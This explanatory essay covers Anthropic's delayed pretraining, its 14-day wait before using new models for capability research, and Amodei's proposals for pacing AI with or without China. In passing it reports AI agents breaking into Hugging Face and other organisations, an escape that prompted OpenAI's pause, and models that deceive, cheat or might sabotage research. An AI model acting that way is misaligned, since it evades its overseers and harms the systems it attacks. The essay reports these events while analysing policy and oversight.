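Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He denied that any incident had caused the delay and said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to the television station WPXI. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

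In its earlier prospectus, Anthropic attributed a delay of "more than a month" only to protecting the new model's weights against theft. By the end of November, it also wanted to improve the model's alignment. The company may have added the second aim as the work went on, or it may have given investors only the reason that mattered most to them.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how Anthropic intended to use the time:

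- It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.
- It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more of its research into similar environments.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it was replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.
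- It was improving the data and environments it uses for training, and checking whether major new algorithms were safe and easy to monitor before it adopted them.

The figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were. Amodei considered it typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, other developers probably have thousands of flaws to fix too, including developers that have not delayed anything.

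Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. The hold will last until the company is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tech Trenches describes the hold as covering only some of the newer models, so it is unclear whether it has exceptions. Existing products remained on sale, and Anthropic had released two new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

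Anthropic can still use unreleased models itself during the hold. METR found that models of this kind caused much of the recent acceleration. Keeping them from customers reduces the danger of misuse but does little about the danger of AI research moving too fast.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He estimated that American models usually lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, and that leading American companies are at most a few months apart. The table compares the delay with those leads, counting "a few months" as three, and also includes the roughly four months for which Anthropic withheld Mythos.

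| Lead | Share used up by a six-week delay | Share used up by a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months over a US rival | 46% | 133% |
| 6 months over Chinese developers | 23% | 67% |
| 12 months over Chinese developers | 12% | 33% |

By this measure, the delay is large in competition with OpenAI or Google but modest in competition with China. If Anthropic's main fear is that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first, it could tolerate several delays of this length. Its American rivals are a more immediate problem, and Congress could impose binding rules on them without China's agreement.

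The percentages probably overstate what Anthropic gave up. They are based on the assumptions that its next model will arrive six weeks later than planned and that the company will make no progress in the meantime. But Anthropic can keep using its computers and improving the models it has already trained. Lifland's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days also accounts for the rest of the industry.

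Faster research also means that a developer gives up more progress during a delay of the same length. If Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as before, it gives up as much by waiting six weeks as it used to by waiting twelve. Its safety staff still get only six weeks, unless AI speeds up their work to the same extent.

### The 14-day rule

Anthropic has also begun an experiment aimed at recursive self-improvement. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the period, and Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer one.

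The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. They may find a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage research, before it affects the successor. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests but short for finding problems that appear only after long use. METR took eleven weeks just to estimate how fast Anthropic was moving.

Anthropic finished training its unreleased models roughly one to two months apart, which gives some idea of how often the rule would apply. If every model advanced the frontier, each would be unavailable for capability research for about a quarter to half of the time before the next one arrived.

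Even so, the rule would slow research by much less than that, because staff can keep using the previous model. If a new model lets them work 10% faster than the old one, fourteen days without it would delay their work by about 1.4 days. If it lets them work 50% faster, the delay would be about seven days. The rule therefore slows research most when a new model is much better than its predecessor, which is also when people have the most reason to study the new model.

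Tech Trenches criticises the exemption for safety work because Anthropic decides for itself what counts. The boundary can be hard to draw. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its alignment but also makes it a better researcher. If staff may use the new model to develop such methods from the first day, some capability research could continue as safety work without anyone intending to break the rule.

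### What the pauses show about stopping alone

Anthropic argued in February that when a careful developer stops, careless ones gain influence. Other companies did keep releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the escape that led to OpenAI's broadest pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra therefore had plenty of alternatives.

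But these releases are weak evidence that anyone took advantage of the pauses. Frontier models take months to train and test, so Anthropic and Google must have done most of that work before OpenAI stopped. Google's releases also came before Amodei publicised Anthropic's delay, although careful readers of the prospectus already knew about it. The releases don't show that either company shortened its safety tests.

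Showing that one pause led to another is just as hard. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause about two weeks after OpenAI did, but it had paused in response to break-ins by its own models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, supported Amodei's call in September for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Google still released four models in about five weeks. No rival appears to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's November announcement, but by early December they had had only a few days to do so.

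The financial evidence is a little clearer, in that the news at least did not set off a rush to sell. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. But the rise does not show that investors were rewarding Anthropic for its caution. Index funds that follow MSCI, which compiles share indexes, had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, so there was little history to compare the rise with.

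The effect on revenue is unknown because neither company has published a figure for sales lost through a pause. A delay to pretraining in November would affect revenue only once customers noticed that a new model was late. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more likely to have reduced sales quickly, though the launch of GPT-6.2 in November limited any loss.

These pauses are a poor test of Anthropic's argument. They lasted weeks, whereas Karnofsky was arguing against a promise that might have stopped the company for years. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in August, so neither fell far behind the other. The summer's break-ins also gave every developer a reason to be more careful, which could have hidden any tendency of rivals to become less careful.

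Companies also choose when to pause. Anthropic delayed its next model when it had three trained but unreleased models, shortly before it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A developer with no models in reserve and little money might lose far more by stopping for six weeks. Companies that expect heavy losses from a pause will usually carry on, so the losses from pauses that do happen will tend to look small.

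The episodes do count against the simpler claim that no company can slow down at all unless a rule binds its competitors. Both companies slowed down without such a rule and remained at the frontier.

### Critics of Anthropic and its answers

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, considers Anthropic the company most to blame for taking risks with recursive self-improvement. On 18 November the institute published a statement in which prominent people condemned the company's pursuit of it, Techkoll reports. The signatories, who included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, also called for limits on Anthropic's political influence. A few months earlier, the institute's own safety index had given Anthropic the highest grade of any developer, though ranking first does not rule out that a company is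 doing something very dangerous.

Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while privately telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage. He is the only source for the claim about private conversations. In its public prospectus, Anthropic instead warned investors that its precautions might slow it down and reduce its revenue.

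Amodei gave a partial answer in an essay published twelve days later, where he called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its successors without human involvement. He thinks today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon. He wants a legal speed limit so that humans stay involved.

This leaves a disagreement about what Anthropic is already doing. The company uses AI heavily to build its next models, and it says it has met the threshold meant to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration. Amodei objects only to a later stage, in which humans no longer take part. If their role shrinks gradually, it may not be obvious when an acceptable practice becomes the one he calls ill-advised. The 14-day rule does not settle this either, because a model may take over most of the research as soon as the two weeks end.

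thezvi is less hostile to Anthropic and supports several of Amodei's proposals. His main complaint is that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without explaining why. Amodei has promised that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". thezvi sees no reason to be confident that the company would discover such a mistake, or that it would then keep the promise. The summer pauses offer some support for Amodei here, since Anthropic did stop part of its training when its models misbehaved. But a break-in at three organisations is easy to recognise, and a well-hidden flaw in a model's goals would not be.

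thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country took part. In his essay, Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first would disappear if everyone stopped together. So although Anthropic often defends its conduct by pointing to competitors, its chief executive might oppose a full pause even without them.

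Outside scrutiny could help settle some of these disputes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both allowed in embedded evaluators, but thezvi writes that neither company has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's separate study on similar grounds, but said the company was still weighing the arguments.

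Tech Trenches made the related criticism that the training delay "drops the rivals and keeps the exit" compared with Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did, because Anthropic decides when the delay ends. Amodei himself writes, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution". He wants legislation partly because a single company that ignored the standards could still put the public at risk.

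## Plans for slowing down with China or without it

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has published two plans for slowing AI development. The first, from 12 September 2026, ends with an agreement between democracies and China. The second, from 30 November, outlines a law that the United States could pass alone. Under either plan, American developers would have to slow down without letting Chinese ones overtake them.

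### The three steps of September

Employees of AI companies had already made a similar request in an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which called on governments to "pace" frontier development, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The signatories wanted governments to do this internationally, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In January, Amodei still thought that slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, Puel (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

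Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also thought that developers could now make good use of extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about later dangers, but researchers can directly study how today's models deceive, cheat and attack other systems. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

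Amodei's first step is for each company to accept embedded evaluators. A company can do this without anyone else's agreement, and Anthropic committed to it at once. Amodei considers it the key to the other steps because evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping its promises. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Amodei calls some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". The companies would probably need an antitrust waiver, or a law that set the limits for them. Until then, he wants them to work on voluntary standards, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s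 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

The third step is an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, which requires a way to verify that each country complies. The steps don't have to happen in this order.

### Four agreements with China

Amodei has raised four kinds of agreement with China. The table lists them from the least restrictive to the most.

| Agreement | What both countries would give up | What someone would have to check |
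|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | One military use of AI | Whether any laboratory, including a secret one, is doing this |
| A global standards body | The freedom to set their own safety standards | Whether developers test their best models honestly, including unreleased ones |
| A limit on recursive self-improvement | Some of the speed that AI adds to AI research | What models are doing inside each company |
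| A full pause | All further gains at the frontier | Whether anyone is still developing more capable models |

Amodei hoped Trump and Xi would agree on the ban at their September summit, according to A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), but they reached no formal agreement on AI there. Both countries would give up little under a ban, since they have already renounced biological weapons under a 1972 convention. But that convention has no inspection system, and *Silly* objects that nobody could detect a violation before the weapon was used. Outsiders could at least check whether each country's public models refuse to help with such weapons. These checks would make a terrorist attack less likely, even if they revealed nothing about military laboratories.

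A standards body would have to inspect companies' internal work as well as test their products. Amodei admits it would be hard to give such a body "real teeth", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. thezvi doubts that, even within the United States, anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

Amodei considers the limit on self-improvement the most important. He told CBS that the most important long-term measure would be for the main powers to jointly limit the speed of AI progress, and called China's possible refusal the "hardest dilemma", according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026). He expects the military advantages of faster progress to make agreement very difficult.

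He considers a full pause unlikely. In June, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) nevertheless offers a draft agreement that would postpone the development of AI far beyond human ability, potentially for decades, and lays out the stages leading up to it.

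A full pause may be easier to verify than a limit on self-improvement, although it is more restrictive. If all large training jobs are banned, any that an inspector finds is a violation. Under a limit on self-improvement, the inspector would have to work out whether a permitted training job had used forbidden help from AI.

### Keeping a lead if China declines

If China refuses, Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" and use some of it for safety. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that American developers could then slow down only by the length of that lead. Amodei estimates the lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so unless it grows, the fallback would provide at most half of the extra two years he hopes for.

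He proposes three ways to protect it:

- Export controls would stop Chinese developers from buying advanced chips and the machines that make them. In November he added remote access to data centres outside China, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).
- Penalties would discourage unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and acquires some of its abilities cheaply.
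- Better security would protect model weights and secret algorithms. A single theft could erase a lead that took a year to build.

Anthropic has long considered chips the most important of these. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. By then the company had also stopped serving majority Chinese-owned businesses, wherever they were based.

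The strategy goes back to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a decisive advantage by controlling the AI supply chain, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He still favoured such an alliance in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he gave the lead a new purpose, which was to let its holders slow down, though he changed his policy towards China much less.

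OpenAI has also supported keeping advanced chips from China. In March 2025 it urged the White House to combine export controls with promoting American AI among allies. Google was more critical that month, accepting balanced controls but complaining that the Biden administration's chip export rules would burden American cloud companies, including Google.

Both companies' leaders have proposed international bodies more powerful than any that now exist. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an inspectorate for the most capable systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreed limit on yearly progress. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a similar monitor and a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. These proposals would need the same inspections as Amodei's third step.

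### The November proposals for American law

Amodei's second essay mostly sets China aside and proposes five principles for legislation by Congress. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and InfoCom describe them in some detail. The last column of the table covers what each principle could achieve if no other country adopted it.

| Principle | What the law would require | If only the United States adopted it |
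|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release | The government would learn of American risks early, but not of foreign ones |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | A dangerous American model could stay out of use, but a foreign one could still appear |
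| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside assessors | American rivals could trust one another's precautions more, but would still know little about China's |
| A speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve later ones | American developers would lose time to any foreign developer close behind |
| Pacing | Power to block training or use when capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up | The delay could last longer than the American lead |

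The first three would be worth having even if China did nothing comparable, because they would slow a careful company only a little. The other two involve deliberately giving up part of the lead.

A federal law would also solve the antitrust problem in the second step of Amodei's September plan, because companies that obey the same statute do not have to agree among themselves to slow down. He wants the law to set minimum standards that states may exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This is a clear change from the draft bill Anthropic showed Congress in October, which would have overridden many state rules.

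The speed limit is the newest idea. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own trial is much shorter, at 14 days.

If each round of self-improvement depends on the newest model, a 60-day wait would limit a company to at most six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait to four, however fast AI could do the research. The rule would change little while a round takes a year anyway, but it would matter a great deal if rounds began to take days, which is the situation Amodei fears.

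But the rule would limit the number of rounds, not how much a model improves in each. Companies could also keep doing research with older models. Anthropic has recently finished new models one to two months apart, so under the proposed law it might train one to three more models before it could use a given model for research. Its research would always use models a few months old, but would still move fast if those models were very good.

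A one-sided wait would quickly erode the American lead if Chinese developers could complete rounds much faster. Suppose American developers are six rounds ahead and limited to four a year. Chinese developers would catch up in three years at six rounds a year, but in nine months at twelve. Congress would therefore need a way to learn how fast Chinese developers were moving and to respond if they sped up.

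### OpenAI's statement of the same day

Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's call for shared safety standards, within hours of Amodei's essay. Amodei's proposals are more detailed and set more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

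Shared standards with outside checks would be useful even if only American companies adopted them, because OpenAI's closest rivals are American. But they would provide no information about Chinese developers. They also wouldn't necessarily slow development, since a company can meet a high standard for monitoring its agents and keep improving them just as fast.

Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak, and others think they are dangerous. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that Amodei would give regulators a kill switch over AI without explaining who would restrain them, and that only large companies could afford to comply. Hot Air suspects that the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations tied to Anthropic. The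 power to block training does need safeguards against abuse, and Amodei would limit it to unacceptable risks and a defined administrative process. Licensing auditors without ties to Anthropic would partly answer Hot Air's objection, but there may be few of them.

Congress may be more receptive next year, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders have called for AI legislation. However, Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly.

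### Slowing down while staying ahead

A country can slow down and still widen its lead, but only if its rival slows down more. Suppose the United States and China each gain 12 points a year on some index of AI capability and the United States is 9 points ahead.

| American gain per year | Chinese gain per year | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 12 points | It stays at 9 points |
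| 8 points | 12 points | It is gone in two and a quarter years |
| 8 points | 10 points | It is gone in four and a half years |
| 8 points | 6 points | It grows by 2 points a year |

Export controls would have to slow China by at least a third for the United States to slow down by a third indefinitely without China gaining on it. Smaller reductions in China's speed would still give the United States more time.

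Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's and growing. Yet Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than a year behind. Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference with, for example, better algorithms or distillation, so even strict chip controls might slow them less than the hardware figures suggest.

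The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, the United States could begin alone and seek an international agreement later. In *America First*, mtslive also questions whether the United States needs China's agreement, since the usual case for coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake the United States. But Amodei's campaign against distillation could weaken the AI Futures Project's argument, because the more successfully American companies stop others from copying their models, the less their own slowdown will hold anyone else back.

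Bauschard doubts that "a lead in AI" is precise enough to plan around, because one country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and drones. He also cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AI with general human abilities. A longer lead gives American developers more time to work on safety, but it may also give China more reason to take risks. Amodei's plan would be safer if the United States could show that it was using its lead to slow down.

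### A two-country race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, models two states that can either race towards artificial superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses has no chance of causing one but gives up 0.15 units of capability. It may still win if it was far enough ahead.

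Four parameters determine what each state does:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe victory, which is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unpredictable the race is. When σ is small, the state that is ahead nearly always wins.

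If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The laggard will match a pause by the leader only if the cost of catastrophe is at least

C = (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

If the gap is 0.2, the winner's advantage is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.1, then P is 0.88 and the laggard's threshold is about 3.6. The laggard will therefore join a pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least that many times as bad as a safe victory is good.

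The model has four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The following table applies the preprint's formulas to three gaps, again with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

| Leader's gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
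|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

Subversion fits Amodei's fallback best, because the United States would slow down while China did not. His rule of slowing down by no more than the size of the lead also makes sense here. With a gap of 0.2, the leader can give up 0.15 and remain slightly ahead. By the same formulas, it would then win 62% of the time instead of 88%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 15% to about 6%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a safe Chinese victory would be, and Amodei considers such a victory a grave danger.

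His third step belongs in Trust, where good verification could turn a race into a mutual pause. But a wider lead can prevent this. If both states rate the harm from a catastrophe at 3, they could agree to pause with a lead of 0.1, but with a lead of 0.2 the laggard would race whatever the leader did. If they rate the harm at 4, the wider lead helps, because both would pause without trusting each other. Export controls could therefore make an agreement easier or harder, depending on how much China fears losing control of AI.

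The model also gives a reason to offer the laggard something. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold at a gap of 0.2 drops from 3.6 to 2.2. This supports sharing the benefits of AI, as Amodei once proposed for countries that joined the democracies' side, more than it supports keeping a lead and promising nothing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also thinks China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, but he would have the United States use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

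These results depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, states choose only once, and they do not have the option Amodei proposes, which is to slow down without pausing. Roussel and colleagues expect that such a middle option would be rational only in very specific circumstances, but they have not modelled it. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes largely from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration rejected a pause. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

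### Checking software and counting missiles

According to Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Amodei mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in his September essay. Those talks produced the first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles in 1972. The two countries limited launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, which each could count with its own satellites, so neither had to trust the other or admit inspectors.

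Parts of AI development are similarly visible. Satellites can find large data centres, and sales records show where many chips went. But two identical data centres can draw the same amount of electricity while one is used to answer customers' questions and the other to design the next model. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argues that AI does not suit arms control based on counting and capping because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons (NIPP 2026).

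To verify the waiting period, an inspector would need to know when a model finished training, what it did in the following weeks, and whether anyone had moved a copy to another site. Ruling out a copy would be hard because one fits on a few disks. This work would be much more like auditing a bank than counting missile silos. Embedded evaluators could do it at a cooperative company, but China and the United States would each have to admit outsiders to their most valuable laboratories.

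A cap on computing power would be easier to verify because it concerns physical chips, but it would weaken every year. If better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, developers under a fixed cap could do the equivalent of nine times as much computing after two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would mean shutting down working computers.

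Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, are pessimistic about a treaty, partly because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that they expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people. They also said that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. If they are right, governments need to develop that technology before the disaster. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they also recommend investing in this technology so that pacing remains an option.

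### Objections from Beijing and Washington

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei's September plan sought "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge about barriers is partly correct, since Amodei openly intends the fallback to keep China behind. Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound but that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He would emphasise what both countries stand to lose.

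NIPP has the opposite suspicion, arguing that China knows it is behind in important areas and would gain by slowing everyone else while it tries to catch up. Critics in each country therefore see a slowdown as a trick by the other, which is another reason promises without verification are unlikely to work.

Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September that "we can’t pause" because "the Chinese won’t pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026). Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

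Amodei replies that pacing AI development is different from pausing it, and that a country with a lead has room for some caution. thezvi agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and thinks it has other ways to restrain China. This works as a reply to Bessent only as long as the slowdown is shorter than the lead. If making AI safe takes longer than that, Amodei would need the agreement with China that he considers so difficult.

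Bessent's claim about China is also an untested prediction. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress argued that it would be foolish not to test it. Bessent later led the American side of the dialogue with Beijing, but he has not promised any limit on the speed of AI development.
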